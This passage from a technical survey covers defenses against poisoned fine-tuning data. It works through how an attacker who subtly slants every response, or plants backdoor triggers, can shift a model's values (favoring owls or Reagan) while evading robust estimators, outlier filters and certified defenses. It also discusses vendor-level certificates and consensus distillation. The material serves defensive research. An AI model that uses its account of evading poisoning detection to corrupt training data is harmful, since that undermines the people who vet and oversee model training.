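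If $\mu$ is the list of clean feature means for the label $+1$, a linear classifier with weights $w$ has an accuracy on clean data of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\lVert w \rVert}\right).$$

The best classifier for clean data uses $\mu$ as its weights. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2}) = \Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or about 92%.

The attacker now shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, so that its mean becomes $-0.01y$. The best classifier for this poisoned data gives the weak features negative weights. On clean data, the strong feature then contributes $+1$ to the product $w \cdot \mu$ and the weak ones contribute $-10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = -1$. These cancel, so accuracy falls to 50%. A company that tested the classifier on more data from the same supplier would still measure 92%.

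| Classifier | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 92% |
| Best for data with weak features shifted against the label | 50% |
| Best for data with weak features shifted toward the label | 90% |
| Strong feature only | 84% |

Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.02$ defeats the first attack. The worst-case search can move each weak feature's mean from $-0.01y$ back to $+0.01y$, or further away to $-0.03y$, so it can make the feature count against the right answer whichever sign the classifier gives its weight. The best robust linear classifier therefore ignores the weak features and uses only the strong one. The theorem guarantees this classifier an accuracy of at least 83.6% on clean data, and its true accuracy is 84.1%. It is eight points less accurate than the clean classifier because it doesn't use the weak features.

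The other guarantees could not cover this attack. The shift to each feature is tiny, but 10,000 of them move an example by a distance of 2, so the total for 50,000 examples is 447 on RAB's scale. A test given the direction of the attack could recognize a single poisoned example 84% of the time, so even by the generous count, about 34,000 of the 50,000 examples have been replaced. The theorem succeeds because it limits the change to each feature separately and doesn't add up the changes.

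The defense also works on real images. Tao and colleagues tested six attacks that changed each color value in CIFAR-10's training images by at most 8 steps out of 255. With ordinary training, the attacks cut accuracy from 95% to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training kept accuracy between 83% and 87%. Training a single model on randomly noised images usually raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

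### In fine-tuning, the response is the label

All these guarantees divide an example into an input and a label, and most of them limit changes to the input. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt is the input and the response is the label. The biasing attacker leaves all 50,000 prompts unchanged but writes every response. Tao and colleagues assign an infinite distance to any label change, so this attack is outside their threat model for every $\epsilon$. Weber and colleagues likewise warn that their certificate doesn't cover flipped labels.

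Rose and Oprea do allow changed labels, but they treat a label as a choice from a short list. A response of even 20 words has more possible values than anyone could list. The company could instead treat each token as a label, with the preceding text as its input. It could then randomly replace some tokens and measure an attack by how many tokens the attack changes. But an honest response and a biased one can differ in almost every token, as can two honest responses. Hiding that difference would take so many random replacements that little of the text would be readable.

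What counts as a correct label is also unclear here. A photograph of a horse has one right label, while a request to explain an API has thousands of acceptable answers. One of them, "a software intermediary", came from a teacher that was promoting a cause. Cloud and colleagues found that even written reasoning with correct answers to math problems could pass on misalignment. An attacker who can choose among correct responses therefore has enough freedom to cause a value shift.

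Selection is even harder to describe as a small change. A supplier who picks 50,000 genuine examples from a larger pool hasn't changed any of them. To apply a size limit, the company would have to pair each selected example with one from an honest sample. Most pairs would have different prompts and responses, so the distances would be large.

Tao and colleagues' theorem fits better if the company buys only the prompts and writes or checks the responses itself. It also fits better when a language model is fine-tuned to choose from fixed labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", and someone trustworthy has checked each example's label. The company would still need a way to measure the distance between two prompts.

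Even a version of the theorem for free text would bound only the average loss on clean training examples, while a value shift appears on other prompts. Draganov and colleagues' student models learned to favor Reagan from concise answers to general questions, and a model can predict such answers well whether or not it favors Reagan. The loss would reflect the change only if the clean data included questions about favorites. Even then, a shift in owl answers from 12% to 40% would raise the average loss on a question about favorite animals by only about 0.19 nats (the unit of loss based on natural logarithms), so a bound with more slack than that could not rule the shift out.

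### Text embeddings as a measure of distance

The company could instead measure distance between embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. A biased response that looks harmless might then be close to an honest one, even if the two share few words. Because embeddings are continuous, the company could also add Gaussian noise to them.

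For a proof, the noise must be added between the attacker's text and the training, so adding noise to a vector doesn't help if the model still trains on the original response. The company could embed each response, add noise to the vector, have a trusted decoder turn the noisy vector back into text, and train only on that text. Hong and colleagues' argument would still apply, because the proof holds for any processing after the noise. An embedding that kept only meaning would also remove signals unrelated to meaning, such as those in the owl-lover's number lists. A slant in the meaning itself would get through to the extent that the noise didn't hide it.

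However, noise small enough to preserve the text's meaning would probably give too small a guarantee to be useful. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and 1,000 dimensions. Noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ in every dimension, about what a radius of 1 requires, would have a length of almost 13 and would completely obscure the text. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ would have a length of about 0.3, which might leave most of the meaning intact, but with 1,000 models the radius would be at most 0.025. If the attacker changed every response, the certificate would cover changes of only 0.0001 each when every model trains on the whole dataset, or 0.0025 with bags of 100. Two honest wordings of the same answer would probably differ by more than that.

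The company would also need a reason to believe that the attacker's changes are small in this space. A text that looks harmless to a reader can still be far from the honest response, and an attacker who knows the embedding model can look for texts whose vectors are misleading. Checking the distance requires an honest response to compare with. If the company generated one for each prompt with a model it trusts, it could reject any purchased response that is too far away, but it could also train on its own 50,000 trustworthy responses instead.

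## Work out what a robust estimator can recover

When an attacker can change every response, the company may have to give up on proving that its model stays the same. It could instead try to prove something weaker, a known limit on the error of some estimate made from the data. A robust estimator is a statistical procedure whose error stays bounded even if a fraction of the data is arbitrary. Researchers have mostly studied robust estimates of the mean, which matter for fine-tuning because each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients.

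### Outlier corruption

Most robust estimators are designed for outlier corruption, in which arbitrary points replace a small share of the data. The classic version is Huber contamination, which dates from 1964. Each point comes from the clean distribution $X$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from a distribution $N$ of the attacker's choice with probability $\epsilon$:

$$P = (1-\epsilon)X + \epsilon N.$$

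In this section $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data, not the size of a change.

Huber's attacker can only add points and doesn't see the clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger attacker who inspects all $n$ clean points and replaces up to $\epsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points. An attacker who swaps 250 poisoned examples into the company's 50,000 fits this model with $\epsilon = 0.5\%$. The biasing attacker would need $\epsilon = 100\%$, but the model requires $\epsilon$ to be below one half.

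### Why simple averages fail

A single point can move a sample mean arbitrarily far. If one of 50,000 points moves by 50,000 units, the mean moves by 1. Such extreme points are easy to find and delete, but when the data has many dimensions, an attacker can shift the mean without them.

Suppose the clean data has 100 dimensions with standard normal noise in each. A typical clean point then lies about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ from the center. The attacker places 1% of the points at distance 10, all in the same direction. Each of these points is a typical distance from the center, but together they move the mean by 0.1. In 10,000 dimensions, where the typical distance is about 100, the same attack would move the mean by 1.

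The median solves this problem in one dimension, where an attacker with 1% of the points can move it by only about 0.013 standard deviations. But taking the median of each coordinate separately works badly in many dimensions. Poisoned points with the value 1 in all 100 coordinates have length 10, so they look ordinary. They raise each coordinate's median by about 0.013, for a combined error of about 0.13, slightly more than the 0.1 by which they move the mean. Tukey's median avoids this growth with dimension by controlling the error in every direction at once, but computing it is NP-hard, which rules it out for high-dimensional data.

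### Filtering

Efficient estimators whose error doesn't grow with the dimension first appeared in 2016. They rely on the fact that an estimator doesn't need to find every outlier, only those that push the mean in a common direction. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$. On average, these points must lie at least $\delta/\epsilon$ from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least about

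$$\epsilon \left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the variance there. Filtering is a way of finding and removing this extra variance:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the points, and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean in that direction, and remove the most extreme points.
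4. Repeat with the remaining points.

The filter also removes some clean points. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the filter can use a cutoff for which more than two thirds of the removed points are outliers, so every round leaves the data cleaner. Another version, with a random cutoff, needs weaker assumptions about the clean data and on average removes at least as many outliers as clean points.

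A second proof shows when it is safe to stop. If at most a share $\epsilon$ of the points is corrupt and the largest variance is at most $1+\lambda$, the error of the mean is at most of order $\delta_0 + \sqrt{\epsilon\lambda}$, where $\delta_0$ is roughly how far the mean of the clean data could move if someone deleted a share $\epsilon$ of it. The company can calculate $\lambda$ from the data it received, but it must assume $\epsilon$.

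### How large an error remains

The remaining error depends on how often clean data takes extreme values. Subgaussian data has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and isotropic data has the same variance in every direction. The table gives the best achievable rates, in standard deviations and without constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | $\epsilon = 0.5\%$ | $\epsilon = 1\%$ | $\epsilon = 10\%$ |
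|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Isotropic, with bounded fourth moments | $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Isotropic and subgaussian | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

An example explains the first row. Suppose 1% of honest values equal 10 and the rest equal 0, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is just under 1. If an attacker replaces the 10s with zeros, the dataset looks exactly like honest data with a mean of 0. No estimator can distinguish the two cases, so an error of order 0.1 is unavoidable. Lighter tails rule out such rare, influential values and allow a smaller error.

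These rates don't depend on the number of dimensions, which is the main advance over the coordinate-wise median. The sampling error does, and is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. More data shrinks the sampling error but not the error caused by the attacker.

### From data points to models

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies filtering to gradients. A few poisoned examples can change a trained model much only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. The algorithm therefore trains a model, computes each example's gradient and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes examples with extreme values in that direction, and trains again. It stops when it finds no more examples to remove.

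The guarantee assumes that, for any model parameters, the gradients of clean examples have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. At the end of training, the average gradient on clean data is then at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus the training procedure's own error. For convex problems, the loss on clean data is therefore close to the lowest possible. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so many quite different models can have a gradient near zero.

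The method did well in experiments where a small share of the training data was poisoned. With 1% of the data corrupted, it held a spam classifier's error to about 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier filters and 3% on clean data. With 10% corrupted in a drug-design task, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other filters and 1.23 without corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues' proof that ordinary data meets the theorem's conditions requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Fine-tuning usually adjusts millions of parameters, far more than the company's 50,000 examples.

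*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) filters training images using a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that one of its middle layers computes from each input. An earlier defense looked for the direction in which these representations vary most. Clean images vary far more in some directions than in others, so that defense could miss poisoned images that differed in a direction where clean ones hardly vary. SPECTRE makes a robust estimate of the clean mean and covariance, then rescales the representations so that clean images would vary equally in every direction, which makes poisoned images easier to spot. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender believes are poisoned and trains a new model on the rest.

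On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, a backdoor planted with 250 poisoned images, each with one altered pixel, worked 89% of the time. The earlier defense failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number tested. In a harder test, with about 62 poisoned images and three different trigger pixels, SPECTRE missed five of the poisoned images.

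These results have no proof for real networks. The theorem behind SPECTRE assumes Gaussian data and requires on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ examples. With the 4,096 dimensions in this experiment and $\epsilon = 5\%$, that is almost 7 billion examples, so Hayase and colleagues first compress the representations to far fewer dimensions.

SEVER and SPECTRE both subtract an average before they look for outliers. If all 50,000 examples share the same lean, the lean is part of that average, so the subtraction removes it. In SEVER's case, training has already adjusted the model until the average gradient is close to zero, so the model has learned the lean and the average gradient no longer reflects it.

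### The same shift, with and without extra variance

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. An attacker picks 500 points at random, 1% of the total, and moves each by 5 in the same direction. The mean moves by $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, and the variance in that direction rises by about $0.01 \times 5^2 = 0.25$.

By chance alone, the largest variance in any direction of such a dataset would be about 1.09. The attack raises it to about 1.25, so the filter finds the direction. If the filter removes every point more than 3.5 from the center in that direction, it catches about 467 of the 500 moved points, along with about 23 clean ones. The remaining 33 moved points shift the mean by only 0.002.

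The other attacker moves all 50,000 points by 0.05 in the same direction. The mean again moves by 0.05, but the distances between points stay the same, so the variance doesn't change. The filter stops in its first round and returns a mean that is wrong by 0.05.

Attacks can fall anywhere between these two. An attacker who moves a share $\epsilon$ of the points must move each by $0.05/\epsilon$ to shift the mean by 0.05. Doing so adds $0.05^2(1/\epsilon - 1)$ to the variance.

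| Share of points moved | Distance moved | Shift of the mean | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The filter would already miss the attack on 10% of the points, because chance variation across 100 dimensions hides an increase of 0.02.

A real teacher would not slant every response by the same amount. If the slant varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would add another 0.0025 to the variance, which is still far too little to notice. A biased teacher might also vary its style more or less than an honest one, but to detect the bias that way, the company would have to know how varied honest responses are.

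### Outliers and small changes together

*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) describes two common types of data corruption: outliers, and small perturbations across all samples, such as those from a biased sensor that shifts every measurement. Statisticians usually measure such perturbations by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far points must move to turn one distribution into another. A biased teacher resembles the sensor if the company can represent each response as a list of numbers.

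Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study an attacker who does both. The attacker first moves every point $x_i$ to a new position $\tilde{x}_i$. The only limit is that the average movement in any one direction $v$ may not exceed $\rho$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|v \cdot (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)\right| \le \rho \quad \text{for every } v \text{ of length } 1.$$

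Then the attacker replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the points with arbitrary ones. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) uses a similar two-step model but a different measure of the small movements.

In earlier work, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee limited the average length of the movements instead. This is a much tighter restriction when the data has many dimensions. If an attacker adds independent noise of size $\rho$ in each of 100 dimensions, every point moves about $10\rho$, although its typical movement in any one direction is only about $\rho$.

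With this combination, movements that are small on average can spoil the variance test that filtering depends on. An attacker with $\rho = 0.05$ and 50,000 points can use the whole budget on two of them, moving each by 1,250 in opposite directions. This leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance in that direction by more than 60. Pittas and Pensia solve the problem by treating such points as additional outliers. They prove that, after any allowed movement, a large majority of the points still has well-behaved variance in every direction, so existing methods such as filtering still work with at most one changed setting. Their result also disproved a conjecture by Nietert and colleagues that no efficient algorithm could reach the best possible error for subgaussian data.

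The final error is of order

$$\delta + \rho,$$

where $\delta$ is the error that outliers alone would cause. For isotropic subgaussian data with $\epsilon = 1\%$, $\rho = 0.05$, 100 dimensions and 50,000 points, outliers contribute about 0.02, small movements 0.05, and ordinary sampling error 0.045, again without constants. Filtering reduces only the first of these.

This guarantee covers an attacker who changes every example, as long as $\rho$ is large enough. But the estimate may then be wrong by about as much as the attacker moved the data.

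### Two worlds with the same data

No cleverer estimator can remove the $\rho$ term, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1.

- In world A, honest data is normally distributed around $-\rho u$. The attacker moves every point by $+\rho u$.
- In world B, honest data is normally distributed around $+\rho u$. The attacker moves every point by $-\rho u$.

In both worlds, the company receives data normally distributed around 0. Whatever estimate $\hat{\mu}$ it computes, it will compute the same one in both worlds. The two true means are $2\rho$ apart, so by the triangle inequality

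$$\lVert \hat{\mu} + \rho u \rVert + \lVert \hat{\mu} - \rho u \rVert \ge 2\rho,$$

and at least one of the two errors is $\rho$ or more. More data doesn't help, since the two distributions are identical, and neither does more computing power.

The sample mean already meets this limit. If the average movement in every direction is at most $\rho$, the mean moves by at most $\rho$, so no estimator has a better worst case, apart from sampling error. If the company faces only the biasing attacker, it gains nothing by replacing the sample mean with a robust estimator.

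The argument also applies to training. Suppose that in one world, an honest teacher would have written neutral responses, but the attacker tilted them slightly toward Reagan. In the other world, an honest teacher had the same slight tilt and nobody interfered. Any training method that uses only these responses produces the same model in both worlds, or the same distribution of models if training is random. To tell the worlds apart, the company needs information from outside the dataset, such as responses it trusts.

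Diakonikolas and Kane use a similar argument to show that outliers make some error unavoidable. With 1% Huber contamination, an attacker can make two normal distributions indistinguishable if their means are up to about 0.025 standard deviations apart, so no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.013 standard deviations.

Under the generous count, a lean of 0.05 standard deviations in every response is equivalent to replacing 2% of them, so the company could set $\epsilon = 2\%$ and the guarantee for subgaussian data would apply. But the guaranteed error bound is of order $0.02\sqrt{\log 50} \approx 0.04$ before constants, about the size of the attack. The guarantee therefore allows nearly all of the attack's effect, even though the attack is inside the threat model.

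### When a small error matters

An error of 0.05 standard deviations is harmless for many purposes, such as estimating the average length of the company's responses or deciding whether a clearly worded email is spam. Small errors become serious when many of them point in the same direction.

Small shifts can add up across features, as in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features. If an attacker shifts 100 independent features by 0.05 each, a company that checks them one at a time might assume $\rho = 0.05$, but the correct value is $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$.

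Errors can also add up over rounds of training. Suppose a company trains each new model on the previous model's responses, and each of 20 rounds introduces an error of 0.05. Random errors partly cancel and would typically total about $0.05 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$. If an attacker shifts the model in the same direction every round and nothing corrects it, the total is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$.

The number of users also matters. If a model recommends one of two equally good products in 52% of its answers instead of 50%, no single customer will notice, but over ten million conversations that adds up to 200,000 extra recommendations.

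Training can also magnify a small error, depending on how firmly the clean data holds the model in place. Let $\theta$ be the model's position along one direction, and suppose the clean loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi\theta^2$, where the curvature $\xi$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the model moves away from its best position. A constant push $g$ from the attacker moves the lowest point to

$$\theta = \frac{g}{\xi}.$$

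With $g = 0.05$, the model moves by 0.05 if $\xi = 1$ and by 5 if $\xi = 0.01$. Concise answers to general questions probably contain little information about which politician a model should admire, so ordinary data may constrain the model only weakly in the directions that a value shift uses. A tight bound on the error in the average gradient would then be a poor predictor of how much the model's behavior changes.

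### When most of the data is bad

If half or more of the data is bad, no estimator can reliably tell which part is honest. With exactly half, the attacker can supply a copy of the honest data shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the dataset shows which half is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can still recover when only a share $\alpha$ of the points is honest and the rest is arbitrary.

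List-decodable learning produces a short list of candidate estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Bad points that resemble the clean ones can't bias the result much, while those that differ a lot form their own clusters, each of which adds a candidate to the list. Picking the right one from $m$ candidates takes only on the order of $\log m$ trusted examples, so ten candidates might need a handful.

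The estimator is too inaccurate to rule out a subtle shift such as the attack considered here, which moves the mean by 0.05. The error in the mean is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors, or about 2 standard deviations when a quarter of the data is honest. Even when the honest share is somewhat above one half, Charikar and colleagues guarantee only that the error is of order $\sigma$.

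A longer list can contain a more accurate candidate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that for Gaussian data, an error of at most $r$ requires a list of about

$$L = \exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{r^2}\right)$$

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent. This number doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows extremely fast as $r$ shrinks. Without constants, a quarter of honest data and an error of 1 call for about seven candidates. An error of 0.05 calls for around $10^{334}$.

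Choosing from that list would take on the order of $\log L / r^2$ trusted examples, or about 300,000. In 100 dimensions, the company could reach the same accuracy by averaging 40,000 trusted examples and ignoring the untrusted ones. In much higher dimensions, choosing from the list could take fewer trusted examples than averaging, but the known algorithm would need an impossibly large untrusted dataset.

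All these methods require some share of the examples to be untouched. The biasing attacker leaves none, unless the company also buys from other suppliers. If every response leans the same way, all the points form one cluster around the wrong mean, and the list may contain no better candidate. The company could still use trusted examples to measure the shift directly. With a trusted sample of 1,600, a shift of 0.05 in a known direction is two standard errors.

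### Attacks that look like natural features

All the estimators above depend on an assumption about clean data, such as bounded variance. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that detecting a backdoor is impossible without such an assumption, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

In one experiment, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible picture. The trained model then leaned toward "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. In another example, the training data was unaltered, but adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make the model answer "tennis ball" because of what the photographs in that class look like. A detector that examines only the data has no principled way to flag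 the hats and accept the tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the hidden assumption in each family of defenses. Methods that look for outliers in a network's representations assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable there, and an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that look like clean ones. Voting over shards, as in Levine and Feizi's work, works well only if the useful features appear in more examples than the attacker can corrupt. Real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples, which limits how many corrupted examples this defense can tolerate while staying accurate.

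Their own defense assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, to compare models that had seen different numbers of red squares. The defense uses an approximation that takes less compute, then removes the examples that appear to contain the strongest feature.

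A distribution-wide attack breaks this assumption in two ways. The signal in each example is weak by design, so one more example makes almost no difference. And if all 50,000 examples carry the signal, every random half carries it too, so there is no clean half to compare against.

False alarms are a related problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that a detector may mistake a clean model's natural weaknesses for a backdoor. A detector of value shifts would have this problem constantly, because unpoisoned datasets, such as the real conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used, are slanted too. Even if the company could measure a dataset's slant perfectly, it would still have to decide how much slant to accept, and in which direction.

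## Count sources or time periods instead of examples

Suppose the company buys its 50,000 examples from ten vendors, 5,000 from each, and the attacker controls the model that writes one vendor's responses. The attack changes a tenth of the dataset, far more than a vote among models trained on small shards can cover. But the attack has size one if the company counts poisoned vendors instead of poisoned examples.

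To certify against bad vendors, the company can train a separate model on each vendor's data. A bad vendor then controls only one model, however many examples it slants. If all ten models agree on an answer, no four bad vendors could have changed the majority vote. Researchers developed such certificates for federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains many models, each on a random subset of the participants, and certifies their majority vote even if the malicious participants tamper with all their data. *FLCert* (2022) proves a similar guarantee, also counted in malicious participants. Larger subsets give each model more data, but they also let a bad vendor into more models. With ten vendors and subsets of two, even a unanimous vote is certified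 against only two bad vendors.

The company can also pick one of the ten models at random for each answer. One bad vendor then changes the rate of owl answers by at most ten percentage points, by the same argument as for shards. With 100 vendors supplying 500 examples each, the limit is one point. These limits hold whatever honest data the bad vendor would otherwise have supplied, so the company doesn't need to know the clean dataset. The drawback is that each answer comes from a model trained on only one vendor's data.

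### Estimating a rate from untrusted batches

Combining the vendors' data can give a more accurate result if the company tracks which vendor supplied each example. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of using data from millions of phones to learn which word people meant by a given typo. Each phone supplies too little data to be useful alone, and some users may be working together to make the system give embarrassing results.

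In their model, each source supplies a batch of $k$ samples. A share $\epsilon$ of the sources is malicious and may send anything, even after seeing all the honest data. Every other source draws its samples from a distribution within total variation distance $\eta$ of the true one. The best achievable error is then of order

$$\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The second term is small because a bad vendor can shift the rate in a large batch only slightly without standing out. Suppose the company wants to estimate how often honest responses name the owl, and the true rate is 12%. In a batch of 5,000, an honest vendor's rate will usually be within two standard errors of that, or 0.9 points. If the bad vendor wrote "owl" every time, it would raise the average over ten vendors by 8.8 points, but anyone comparing the vendors would notice. To pass as honest, it must stay within about 0.9 points,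 which moves the average by only 0.09 points.

The table gives the order of the error when a tenth of the sources is malicious, without constant factors.

| Samples per source | Honest sources match the truth ($\eta = 0$) | Honest sources are off by up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.14 points | 2.1 points |

More data does not shrink $\eta$. Qiao and Valiant's proof implies that even with infinitely many sources, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\eta + \epsilon/\sqrt{8k}$, because two different true distributions can produce the same data. The same problem arises when every data point moves slightly. The term $\eta$ has to cover both honest differences between vendors and any bias they share. If every vendor's responses lean two percentage points toward the owl, the batches all agree, so the estimator detects no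 anomaly and returns 14%.

The constants in the proven bounds are also too large to be useful with ten vendors. Qiao and Valiant guarantee an error of at most $3\eta + 60\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ for a single rate, but only if fewer than one source in 900 is malicious. With 5,000 samples per source, their proof also requires billions of sources. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a much faster algorithm whose guarantee covers up to 40% malicious sources. For one bad vendor in ten with 5,000 samples each, its error bound is about 11 points, which is no better than pooling all the data. In simulations, however, the algorithm did nearly as well as an estimator that was given the identities of the bad batches.

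In the running case, the company would also have to know which feature of the text to compare, since the biasing attacker's responses never mention their cause.

### Training on several vendors' data

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended this idea from estimating rates to training models. They measure how far apart two vendors' datasets are by the largest difference in average loss that any model in the allowed class $\mathcal{H}$ could show between them:

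$$d(S_i, S_j) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \widehat{R}_i(h) - \widehat{R}_j(h) \right|.$$

Their method trusts a vendor if its dataset is close to those of at least half of the others, then trains on all the trusted data. A bad vendor that passes this test must be close to at least one honest vendor, so including it does little harm. With $S$ sources, fewer than half of them malicious, the error beyond that of the best model is typically of order

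$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)Sk}} + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For one bad vendor in ten, this is about 0.006, compared with 0.014 for training on a single honest vendor's 5,000 examples. The company gains from combining vendors even if it cannot tell which one is bad, but it loses this benefit if it merges the data before looking for poison. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any method that ignores the sources, there are tasks on which one bad vendor in ten can push the error above 1.4% with at least a 5% probability, however much data each vendor supplies. Even if the company keeps the sources separate, adding more vendors doesn't remove the attacker's effect unless each vendor also supplies more examples.

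This theory assumes that all honest vendors draw from one distribution, and it doesn't transfer easily to language models. A model with a billion parameters can probably fit one vendor's responses closely while failing on another's, so every pair of vendors would look far apart.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each vendor with a small reference dataset that the company trusts. Vendors whose data resembles the reference set get more weight in training. Their bound on the final model's loss includes the term

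$$2\sum_i w_i\, d(\mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{D}_T),$$

where $w_i$ is vendor $i$'s weight and $d(\mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{D}_T)$ its distance from the trusted distribution. The bound doesn't limit the number of bad vendors, so it still applies if all ten share a bias. It grows with that bias, however, and the company has to measure the distance from a limited sample. A rate measured on 500 trusted examples has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so a smaller bias would probably go unnoticed.

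Honest vendors may also differ for good reasons, such as serving different customers. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) allows for such differences. It proves that several popular methods, including those that score each source for suspicion and drop the worst, can have an error of order $\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}$ when the model has $d$ parameters. The known lower limit is $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$, a thousand times smaller for a model with a million parameters. Each bad source can lie at an ordinary distance from the others while all the bad ones push in the same direction. Filtering addresses this weakness for individual points. Tian and colleagues apply it to the sources' average gradients and come close to the lower limit, but they assume that the loss is convex near its minimum. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026)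 estimates a mean when the good batches may also be shifted and partly corrupted.

### Multi-Source Consensus Distillation

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested a method for language models that keeps what the vendors' data has in common. They call it Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. It relies on the idea that vendors hired for the same task will all teach that task, while their unwanted side effects will differ. The method has three steps:

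1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each vendor's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. Write a new response to every training prompt, one token at a time, from a combination of the teachers' probabilities for the next token.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses instead of the vendors' originals.

The third step leaves the company with one ordinary model, so it doesn't have to run all the teachers for every answer.

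The method depends on how the second step combines the probabilities. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The base-relative rule compares each teacher with the base model. If the teachers all raise or all lower a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise, the token keeps its base probability. The rule then rescales the results in the same way.

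Suppose one vendor's data makes its teacher favor owls, while the other vendor's data leaves preferences alone.

| Next-token probability | Dolphin | Owl | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Biased vendor's teacher | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Honest vendor's teacher | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Average of the teachers | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Minimum rule | 48% | 19% | 32% |
| Base-relative rule | 50% | 12% | 38% |

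Averaging keeps half of the bias. The minimum rule keeps some of it because the biased teacher also lowers the other animals' probabilities, and rescaling then raises the owl's share. The base-relative rule removes all of the bias in this example. If the honest teacher had also raised the owl's probability, from 12% to 13%, and lowered the dolphin's by one point, the rule would have kept that one-point increase.

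The base-relative rule can also weaken a lesson that the vendors share. In an example from Narang and colleagues, two teachers raise one token's probability from 10%, to 50% and 38% respectively, but differ on the other two tokens. The minimum rule gives that token a probability of 100%, while the base-relative rule gives it only about 30%.

### Tests on hidden preferences and medical advice

One experiment used subliminal learning. Both training sets taught an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a copy of the model told to prefer pandas, and the other contained lists from a copy told to prefer eagles. The researchers removed lists that named the animal. After consensus training with the base-relative rule, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke. It named pandas in 5.2% of answers, compared with 4.6% for the base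 model, and named eagles slightly less often than the base model did. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. Training one model on all the data, or averaging the teachers' adapters, kept more of the preferences.

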